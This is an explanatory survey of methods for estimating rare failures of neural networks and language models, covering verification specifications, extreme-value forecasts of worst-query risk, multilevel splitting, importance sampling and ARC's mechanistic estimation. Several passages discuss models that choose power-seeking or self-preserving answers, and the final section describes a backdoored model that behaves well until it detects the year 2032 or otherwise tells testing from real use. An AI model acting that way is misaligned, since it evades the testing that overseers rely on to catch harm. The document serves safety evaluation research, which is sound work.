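A proof needs a specification that the verifier can use. "The output never exceeds 1.5" and "the network never answers 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is close and on a collision course" can both be written as formulas, but nobody can write one for "at least two of three trained reviewers would call this message allowed". Christiano thought that this problem looked, at first sight, more like an unfixable deal-breaker than the difficulty of verifying large networks did.

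One way to prove a bound without knowing the correct answers is to make assumptions about them. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) assumes a known limit on how fast the true value can change, and uses it to bound the difference between a network's numerical prediction and the true value. In the simplest case, the network is exactly right on a training example, and neither its prediction nor the true value changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. At a distance $r$ from the example, the two can then differ by at most $2Lr$. This bound is small close to the training data, but when inputs have many dimensions, most of them are far from every example. The assumption is also hard to justify for text, because changing a single word can change the correct label of a message.

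Christiano offered three other replies, none of which he considered satisfactory on its own:

- **A slow model of the overseer.** Developers could train a model to predict what a competent overseer would say about any output, and use it as the specification. They would then have to trust this model. But it never has to run in the finished product, so it can be much slower and more careful than the system it checks. Verification would turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one.
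- **Building up from something simpler.** If many copies of a simpler system, working together, can act as the overseer, a trusted model of the simpler system provides a trusted model of the overseer. Developers could repeat this to verify more and more capable systems. The first system still needs a specification of its own, though it might be weak enough, or answer a narrow enough range of questions, to make one possible.
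- **Doing without a full specification.** Developers could extend a program that recognizes catastrophic outputs so that it also judges the impossible situations available to a cheating adversary, and then search for failures among those. If the search finds nothing, this would be statistical evidence instead of a proof.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that these ideas would be practical. Most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas a model of a careful overseer would take a lot of resources to consult. Shah suspected that a worst-case guarantee would require orders of magnitude more queries than training the system, and that the ratio would get worse as the environment became more complex. Using verification only to carry a guarantee from one model to another seemed to Shah possible in theory, but he expected it to take a great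 deal of resources in practice.

Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should make verification take only somewhat more computation. He also questioned whether the number of queries had to be so large. Verification might add little to the total computation if every model has a close neighbor that satisfies the property and the behavior that developers are training is hard to learn.

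The competition results give some support to Shah's view. All the specifications were simple formulas that took almost no compute to evaluate, yet the winning tool left more than a third of the questions about small vision transformers unsettled. For the message filter, the specification would probably be a second language model that imitates the reviewers, and a verifier would have to reason about both models at once. The sentence classifiers in the competition had about 4,000 parameters, while even small language models have hundreds of millions. But a property such as "never gives a catastrophic answer" may be much easier to satisfy than "always gives the label the reviewers would choose", and Christiano's argument depends mainly on properties of the first kind.

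## Forecasting the worst input in a larger sample

When nobody can verify a system, a tester can still use $p(x)$ for $m$ tested inputs to estimate how high the largest $p(x)$ is likely to be among $n$ future ones. Usually $n$ is far larger than $m$. For example, a developer might test a thousand requests before release and receive billions afterwards. Simulating the deployment doesn't remove this gap. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's simulations of this kind lose resolution once a behavior is rare enough.

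Jones and colleagues call the largest $p(x)$ among $n$ sampled inputs the *worst-query risk*. They forecast it by extrapolating from the highest values of $p(x)$ in the test.

### The statistics of largest values

The method comes from *extreme value theory*, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The sum of many independent draws tends to follow a bell curve for almost any distribution, and a similar theorem covers the largest draw. If the distribution of the largest draw, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, the reversed Weibull family covers many quantities with a finite maximum, and the Gumbel family covers many distributions in between, including the bell curve.

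Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. The probability that a Gumbel variable with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$ exceeds $z$ is

$$S(z) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(z-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(z-\mu)/\beta} \quad \text{for large } z.$$

$S$ is called the survival function. Taking logarithms gives $\log S(z) \approx -z/\beta + \mu/\beta$, which is a straight line. If the assumption holds, a plot of $\log S$ against the highest test scores should be roughly straight, and the tester can extend the line to rarer inputs.

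The reason given for expecting a Gumbel tail is an analogy. A language model's error falls predictably as developers use more computation to train it, and drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization. This is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether it works.

### From ten scores to a forecast

The forecast takes five steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

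1. Measure $p(x)$, which Jones and colleagues call the *elicitation probability*, for each of the $m$ test inputs.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so no forecast can exceed 1. A probability of $10^{-6}$ has a score of −2.63, and 0.99 has a score of 4.6.
3. Estimate what share of all inputs would score at least as high as each of the top ten. A standard estimate for the $i$th highest is $i/(m+1)$.
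4. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, to these ten points by least squares. The slope $a$ is negative.
5. Find the score $Q(n)$ that one input in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

For the last step, set $S = 1/n$. Then $-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b$, so

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The paper by Jones and colleagues prints $\log n - b$ in the numerator, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the plus sign. Converting $Q(n)$ back to a probability $p_n$ gives

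$$-\log p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a},$$

so $-\log p_n$ shrinks as a power of $n$.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 inputs, of which the highest has a probability of about $10^{-4}$ and the tenth highest about $10^{-6}$. Roughly one input in 1,000 then reaches $10^{-4}$ and one in 100 reaches $10^{-6}$. To keep the arithmetic simple, draw the line through these two points alone. When $n$ grows tenfold, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and every further tenfold increase multiplies it by 2/3 again:

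| Number of inputs, $n$ | Probability that one input in $n$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.45 |

The example also confirms the sign in front of $b$. Here $a$ is about −5.68 and $b$ is about −19.5. With the minus sign, the formula would give 0.986 for $n = 100$, but the line passes through $10^{-6}$ there. The minus sign must be a misprint, because it would have made the forecasts absurd.

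The forecast of 0.017 is sensitive to the highest score. If the highest probability had been $10^{-3.5}$, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would be 0.064, and if it had been $10^{-4.5}$, the forecast would be 0.003.

Even if the line in the example were exactly right, the forecast would be uncertain, because the largest $p(x)$ among 100,000 inputs depends on which inputs are drawn. The chance that at least one of $n$ inputs exceeds the one-in-$n$ level is about 63%. In the example, the largest $p(x)$ would lie between 0.007 and 0.088 nine times in ten.

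### Behavior frequency and aggregate risk

The tester can also use the same line to forecast the *behavior frequency*, which is the share of inputs whose $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The tester finds the $n$ at which the line reaches $\tau$ and takes $1/n$ as the forecast. In the example, the line reaches 0.5 at an $n$ of about 2.4 billion, so about one input in 2.4 billion would fail more often than not.

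The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the system answers each of $n$ inputs once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr).$$

Jones and colleagues forecast this risk by simulation. They draw most of the $p(x_i)$ from the tested values and take the rarest ones from the fitted line. As with repeated use of a classifier, this risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low.

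### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological agents. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The targets were two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models. For most tests, $p(x)$ was the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

They split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to $-\log p$. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries instead of the worst ones. The table shows the mean absolute error in powers of ten.

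| Quantity | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means that the line's typical forecast of worst-query risk was wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal fit. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's mean error from 2.0 to 1.3 but hardly changed the log-normal fit's.

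These results are better than a naive method would give, but a factor of 50 is a large error for a safety decision. The largest sizes also had few independent trials, because once the tester has set aside a test set, 100,000 queries contain only one deployment set of 50,000 or more.

In a smaller experiment with a more realistic definition of failure, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. The mean error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst future query would be no worse than the worst tested one. Probabilities were much higher than in the larger experiment, which left less room for error on this scale. The forecast was above 0.5 in three quarters of the cases where a deployment query reached 0.5 but no test query had.

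The method also worked when the inputs weren't attacks. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant, such as to give legal advice in a neutral tone, and measured how often each led the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The mean error was 0.06 powers of ten for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal fit, but the two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of questions.

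### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum found that one cause of error in these forecasts is the ranking in step 3. The highest of $m$ scores is usually rarer than its assigned share of $1/(m+1)$, so the line tends to predict too much growth. Even when the true tail is perfectly straight, a forecast for 100 times as many inputs as the tester measured is, on average, as high as the worst score expected from 460 times as many. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates, and why the overestimates grew as they forecast further ahead.

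The line overshoots if the highest scores level off and undershoots if they grow faster than the line.

A more dangerous forecasting error occurs when future inputs include a rare kind that the test missed. A test of 1,000 messages from the filter's traffic will usually include no coded ones, so its ten highest scores will come almost entirely from multilingual messages. The next 100,000 messages will almost certainly include coded ones, but their error probability of 0.60 can't be inferred from those ten scores.

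Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on 85,601 real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, with 200 random draws for each combination of test size and deployment size. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at one or more deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

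These figures come from the worst deployment size for each model and from fewer test prompts than Jones and colleagues used, so they are not a fair estimate of the usual error. For a similar measure of offensive replies on one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but nearly right with 5,000. For most of the other quantities Jones and colleagues examined, such as reply length, the average forecast from 5,000 test prompts was too high.

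Researchers have proposed changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 and left the model able to answer normally. Earlier training runs on those prompts had also improved the forecasts, but the models then replied mostly with asterisks. The approach needs a deployment-sized sample to train on, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of input that nobody has collected.

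### Forecasting without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues use a simpler formula that makes no assumption about the shape of the tail. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of inputs with $p(x) \leq \tau$. If $n$ future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, then

$$\Pr\left[\max_{i \leq n} p(x_i) > \tau\right] = 1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The tester estimates $F(\tau)$ by the share of tested inputs with $p(x) \le \tau$. If one of 1,000 tested inputs has $p(x) > 0.1$, the estimate of $F(0.1)$ is 0.999. Under this estimate, the chance that at least one new input has $p(x) > 0.1$ is about 9.5% in the next 100 inputs and about 63% in the next 1,000.

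Angell and colleagues tested the formula on their estimates for the reworded harmful requests. They put a random 30% in the test set and the rest in the deployment set, and report that the predictions were accurate at a range of thresholds. But because each request had 25 rewordings, nearly every request in the deployment set also had some rewordings in the test set. The experiment therefore shows that the formula can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them for new requests.

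The formula always predicts that no future input will be worse than the worst tested one. If none of 1,000 tested inputs exceeds $\tau$, the estimate of $F(\tau)$ is 1, and the predicted chance of exceeding $\tau$ is zero for any number of future inputs. By the $3/n$ rule, though, up to about 0.3% of inputs could still exceed $\tau$. If 0.3% do, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 exceeds it is about 95%. Jones and colleagues' line can be extended past the worst tested input, but only by assuming that the tail stays straight.

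Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their importance-sampling estimates of $p(x)$ as the input to the line, instead of the probability of one specific sentence.

### Why a forecast is not an upper bound

All these forecasts assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum tested one such case in the password game. They used results from only the mildest kind of attack to forecast the results for stronger kinds, and the typical forecast error grew from about 1.8 to 3.7 powers of ten.

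A very small change in the distribution can change the worst case in a large sample. Suppose that two in every 100,000 messages start to use a new code that the filter always mislabels. A fresh test of 1,000 messages would have only a 2% chance of including at least one of them, but the next 100,000 messages have an 86% chance. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures but have very different worst cases in a large enough sample.

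Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using the highest probabilities seen so far. This gives warning of gradual changes and shortens the extrapolation. Before release, the extrapolation can be very long. The ten highest of 1,000 scores cover one tenfold range of rarity, from one input in 100 to one in 1,000, so a forecast for a billion inputs extends the line over six more tenfold ranges. The longest forecasts of worst-query risk in the experiments covered just under three tenfold ranges.

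The line cannot be used to estimate the supremum over the whole input domain. Because $a$ is negative, $n^{1/a}$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the forecast probability approaches 1 for any test results in which the ten highest scores are not all equal. Even if a system's design guaranteed that $p(x)$ never exceeded 0.05, the forecast would eventually exceed 0.05 and approach 1.

A tester could instead fit a distribution with a finite maximum, which might give an estimate below 1. But that estimate would still be based on the highest scores in the test, so for the message filter it could easily be near 0.05 and fail to account for the coded messages.

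## Estimating the share of failing inputs when none has been found

Forecasts based on the highest values of $p(x)$ require test results that differ. For a deterministic system, every $p(x)$ is 0 or 1, so if all the tests pass, every result is 0 and the forecasts have no trend to extrapolate. A more useful quantity is the *failure rate* $\mu$, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution $D$ fails. For a deterministic system, this equals the average error under $D$.

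By the $3/n$ rule, a million tests without a failure show that $\mu$ is at most about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, with 95% confidence. Several methods try to estimate failure rates far lower than the same number of plain tests could detect.

### From a failure rate to the worst case

A failure rate under $D$ also limits the failure rate under similar distributions. Suppose real inputs follow a distribution $Q$ that gives no input more than $M$ times its weight under $D$. Adding up the weights of the failing inputs gives

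$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \text{ fails}] = \sum_{x \text{ fails}} Q(x) \leq M \sum_{x \text{ fails}} D(x) = M\mu.$$

If $\mu = 10^{-12}$ and $M = 10^6$, the failure rate under $Q$ is at most $10^{-6}$, so a million inputs from $Q$ produce at most one failure on average. The bound can't be improved without more information, because $Q$ might give every failing input exactly $M$ times its usual weight. If the system is deterministic and $M\mu$ is below 1, then $M\mu$ is also the CVaR with $\alpha = 1/M$.

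In the worst case, $Q$ puts all its weight on one input $x$, so $M = 1/D(x)$. The bound then rules out a failure at $x$ only if $\mu$ is smaller than $D(x)$, which is a very strict condition for text. If $D$ draws 20 tokens independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, each message has probability about $10^{-94}$. A failure rate of $10^{-12}$ then means about $10^{82}$ failing messages.

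A low failure rate therefore protects against moderate changes in the traffic, but not against someone who already knows a failing input. For attackers who still have to search, *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* suggests treating a red team (people who try to make the system fail) as a random process that produces inputs. Even if the team has never succeeded, its process may have a small probability of success, which one can try to estimate. The bound then covers any attacker who is at most $M$ times as likely as the red team to produce any given input, though $M$ is hard to know for a real attacker.

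### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a score that is negative when the system is right and reaches 0 when it fails, such as the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. A typical version works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from $D$ and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the scores reach.
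3. Discard the other 9,000 inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly, many times over. Reject any change that takes it below the level, and accept the others with probabilities that keep the copies distributed as $D$ would distribute inputs above that level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0.

The estimate of $\mu$ is the product of the shares of inputs that passed each level. If there are six levels and a tenth of the inputs at each level pass, the estimate is $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$.

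Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied this method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. In their first experiment, they made 1,000 small changes to each copy, so each level took about ten million runs of the network. With that many runs per level, splitting saves little when $\mu = 10^{-6}$. When $\mu = 10^{-12}$, however, twelve levels take about 120 million runs, while plain sampling needs three trillion for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

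That experiment used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already determined whether the network could fail in each of 500 cases, and it could in 172. Splitting found a failing input in all 172 and gave an estimate of zero in the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest failures even with ten billion samples per case. Plain sampling took about three minutes per case, compared with three seconds for splitting.

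Webb and colleagues then tested image classifiers, with $D$ uniform over small changes to one image. The largest network had about two million parameters. The estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them, but there was no comparable check on the smaller estimates. Estimates for the CIFAR-10 classifier needed more changes per copy to be as accurate as those for the handwritten-digit classifier in the same experiment, whose images have about a quarter as many dimensions.

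Webb and colleagues also applied the method to a digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. After about 20 rounds of this training, the classifier's failure rate for changes of up to 0.3 began to rise.

If no failing input exists, the level never reaches 0 and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, and report zero. In the digit experiment this threshold was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. A reported zero does not prove that no failing input exists. Like a gradient-guided search, splitting can get stuck if scores don't rise on the way to a failure. Webb and colleagues also warn that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary.

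Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, later turned splitting into a test of whether the failure rate is below a critical level, with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined splitting with regression to estimate robustness over all meaningful inputs, described by a program that generates them, rather than over the neighborhood of one input.

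### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code, and drew each token independently. A model "failed" on an input if its top choice for the next token was a particular target token. For most combinations of model and distribution, they picked 256 targets with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

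Two of the methods use importance sampling, as in the estimates of $p(x)$ for a single input, but the tester draws inputs instead of outputs from a proposal distribution $Q$. Each failing input $x$ gets the weight $D(x)/Q(x)$. One method uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token raises the target's score, and makes the tokens that raise it more likely to be drawn at each position. It draws the tokens independently, so it can miss a failure that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. The other method takes a random walk through inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score.

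Wu and Hilton's third method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, doesn't look for failing inputs. It uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which the last step computes a score for every token:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations.
2. Choose a direction that matters for the target token.
3. Split each set of activations into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$, in such a way that the two parts are uncorrelated.
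4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, which gives $n^2$ artificial sets of activations.
5. Report the share of these for which the target token would win.

Suppose the target wins only when $a$ and $b$ both take unusual values, each with probability 1 in 10,000. If they are independent, the failure rate is $10^{-8}$. Among 65,536 runs, about 6.6 have an unusual $a$ and 6.6 an unusual $b$, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 have both, so the estimate is correctly $10^{-8}$. However, uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. If an unusual $a$ never occurs with an unusual $b$, the true rate is zero, but the estimate is still about $10^{-8}$.

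As a simple baseline, Wu and Hilton also fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were wrong, calculated from the mean squared errors that Wu and Hilton report for the logarithms of the estimates.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
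| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk was clearly ahead on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The results overstate every method's accuracy, because the researchers first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A tester who needed the estimates wouldn't have those probabilities.

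Importance sampling and ordinary multilevel splitting both have to find failing inputs. Wu and Hilton give an example in which that is infeasible but the failure rate is easy to estimate. SHA-256 is a standard function that maps any input to 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a given output, but treating the function as random gives a probability of about $2^{-256}$ for each output. Such cases are why they remain interested in methods like quadratic logit decomposition, although it performed worse than importance sampling. Using many more runs didn't close the gap, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main source of error.

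### Splitting inside the network

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs, because activations are numbers that can be changed slightly, while words are not. The method fits a distribution to the activations from random inputs, then raises the level in steps until the target token is the model's most likely output. At each level, the gradient of the fitted distribution helps keep the copies close to typical activations.

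This avoids having to find a failing text, but it introduces two sources of error. Some activations the method reaches may not correspond to any text. The estimate also depends on how quickly the fitted distribution falls off far from the data. Parulekar and Liu chose a heavy-tailed distribution because a bell curve typically gave about five times the loss in their tuning runs. They still traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

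They also object to the way Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Wu and Hilton's main measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is why the estimates needed adjusting first. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true rate $\mu$ and an estimate $\hat\mu$, it is

$$\mu^{\alpha-2}\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} \frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when $\hat\mu = 0$, and $\alpha$ sets the relative cost of underestimates. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the costs of a tenfold error are:

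| | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 1.40 | 6.70 |

Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models and distributions. With $\alpha = 1.5$, their method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, quadratic logit decomposition did better than their method because most of its errors were overestimates. Someone who wants to avoid false reassurance might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition, even though it is less accurate. But a method that tends to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound, and the tendency could disappear on another model.

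Importance sampling did much worse than in Wu and Hilton's comparison, because it often found no failing input for the rarest targets and gave an estimate of zero. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and the value of $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero for a true rate of $10^{-7}$ incurs a loss of about 334, so a few zeros can dominate a method's average loss. Wu and Hilton had replaced the zeros with a small positive number.

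The measured rates are imprecise for the rarest targets. A target with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. This error is small compared with the errors of the methods, whose spread across targets ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Both studies cover only single-token outputs of very small models, and a developer could block a dangerous single token with a simple filter.

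### Estimating from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to go further and estimate failure rates from the way a network computes its output. *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe detector flags an output only if it is extreme in 20 particular directions at once, and for each direction the researchers find a feature inside the model that makes the output extreme in that direction. If each feature is active with probability 1/100 and the features are independent, the estimated failure rate is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is too low for any test to reveal.

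The group's simplest general method treats the model and the detector as one network and describes the activations of each layer by a multivariate Gaussian distribution:

1. Start with a mean and a covariance matrix for the inputs.
2. At each linear step, compute the new mean and covariance exactly.
3. At each nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, the result is no longer Gaussian. Replace it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance.
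4. At the output, compute the probability that the detector's score is above its threshold.

Step 3 can cause large errors for rare events. Suppose a score is the sum of 100 independent ReLU outputs, each with a standard Gaussian input. Its mean is 39.9 and its standard deviation is 5.84. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation exceeds 75 with probability $9 \times 10^{-10}$. The true probability is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, more than 50 times as high. The error arises because ReLU outputs are skewed towards large values, and the mean and covariance don't reflect this skew.

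A better description of each layer would reduce that error, but the group considers the whole layer-by-layer approach flawed for two other reasons.

The first is that the method does not keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$ that is "yes" for half of all inputs, and passes on both $x$ and $h(x)$. The next layer computes $h(x)$ again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. But if $h$ is too complicated for the method to relate $h(x)$ to $x$, it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

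The second problem is that a probability distribution over activations is too restrictive. If it includes only activations that some input can produce, it corresponds to some distribution of inputs, and the estimate is zero unless that distribution contains a failing input. Suppose a function is equally likely to have no failing input or exactly one among $N$, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of the failure rate is $1/(2N)$, but this kind of method would usually have to give 0. If the distribution also includes impossible activations, and the network checks its own activations for consistency, the method would predict that these checks sometimes fail, although they always pass in reality. The group suggests tracking summary properties, such as averages of products of activations, without requiring that an actual distribution exist with all of them.

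### Wide random networks

In May 2026, the group showed that an approach of this kind can beat sampling in a special case (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Their method tracks *cumulants*, a series of quantities that begins with the mean and the covariance and goes on to describe skewness and other departures from a Gaussian. It computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without ever running the network on an input.

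The theorem concerns the average output of a network with $n$ neurons in each layer. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, while the new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. For a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, the new method is a thousand times faster, apart from constant factors that depend on the number of layers.

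The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights, Gaussian inputs, polynomial nonlinearities, and a fixed number of layers as $n$ grows. The saving applies when the required error is at most about $1/n$. The guarantee is an average over random networks, so it doesn't cover every individual network.

In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

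The method was especially good at estimating small probabilities. Wu and colleagues changed networks with four hidden layers so that each output showed whether a value exceeded a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a hundred times too small to detect with that many samples. It outperformed the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly a hundred times smaller than that.

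These networks are freshly initialized and untrained. Training selects the weights for their effects, and *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* says that treating a trained model as random would give a terrible estimate of its failure rate. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the research program to a proof by induction, with this result as part of the base case. The inductive step would follow the network through training, and the researchers expect it to be much harder. One idea is to separate the weights into a part that training has shaped and a part that still looks random. Wu and colleagues think this will probably require a record of the training process. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and there is none for real messages.

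The group has since launched a public contest to improve the estimators. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entry from August, combines a layer-by-layer estimate with a smaller contribution from sampling and reduces a baseline's error by about 25%. The contest still uses random networks.

### Counting is hard in general

One objection is that no efficient method can estimate failure rates for every network. A network can encode a logic puzzle like the one in Wurm's proof, in which each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. The network's failure rate is then the share of true-or-false assignments that solve the puzzle. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can approximate this share for every puzzle.

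The Alignment Research Center accepts this but replies that a reasonable guess may be enough. If a condition involves three different variables, a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. Treating 100 such conditions as independent gives an estimate of $(7/8)^{100}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. This is exactly the average share across puzzles whose conditions are chosen at random, though the share for a particular puzzle may be very different. Patterns in the conditions can improve the guess. For instance, if most of the statements have the form "A is true", an assignment with many true variables will tend to satisfy many conditions at once, so the estimate should be higher.

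If someone designed the puzzle to have many solutions, the guess could be far too low. The group replies that the training process chose the network, so an estimator that follows training step by step could use the same information that training used. It also argues that the estimate needn't be accurate in absolute terms. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a system that sometimes chooses them deliberately will fail much more often than a harmless system, which will hardly ever take one by accident.

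A former researcher at the group is skeptical in the essay *Low Probability Estimation*. After a year there, the researcher still can't explain what it would mean for an estimate to include everything the training process "knows". One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. This could happen in so many unlikely ways that the researcher doesn't see how to add up their probabilities.

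The essay also points out that some of the information needed for an estimate isn't in the network. Suppose a system fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure rate is $8 \times 10^{-12}$. But if a tenth of the prompts with one property also have a second, and a tenth of those have the third, the rate is $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or 250,000 times as high. The group holds that an estimator needs to account for such a correlation only if the model itself represents it. The essay calls this reasonable for detecting deliberate misbehavior, but says it leaves little hope of predicting ordinary accidents, because a model usually contains no information about how often they will happen.

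### A trigger that nobody can produce yet

A system that behaves well during testing and pursues other aims later must be able to tell when it is being tested. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can account for this by choosing a $D$ that includes messages with future dates. A system that needs more convincing evidence may still occasionally mistake a test for real use, which would give it a higher failure rate than an honest system.

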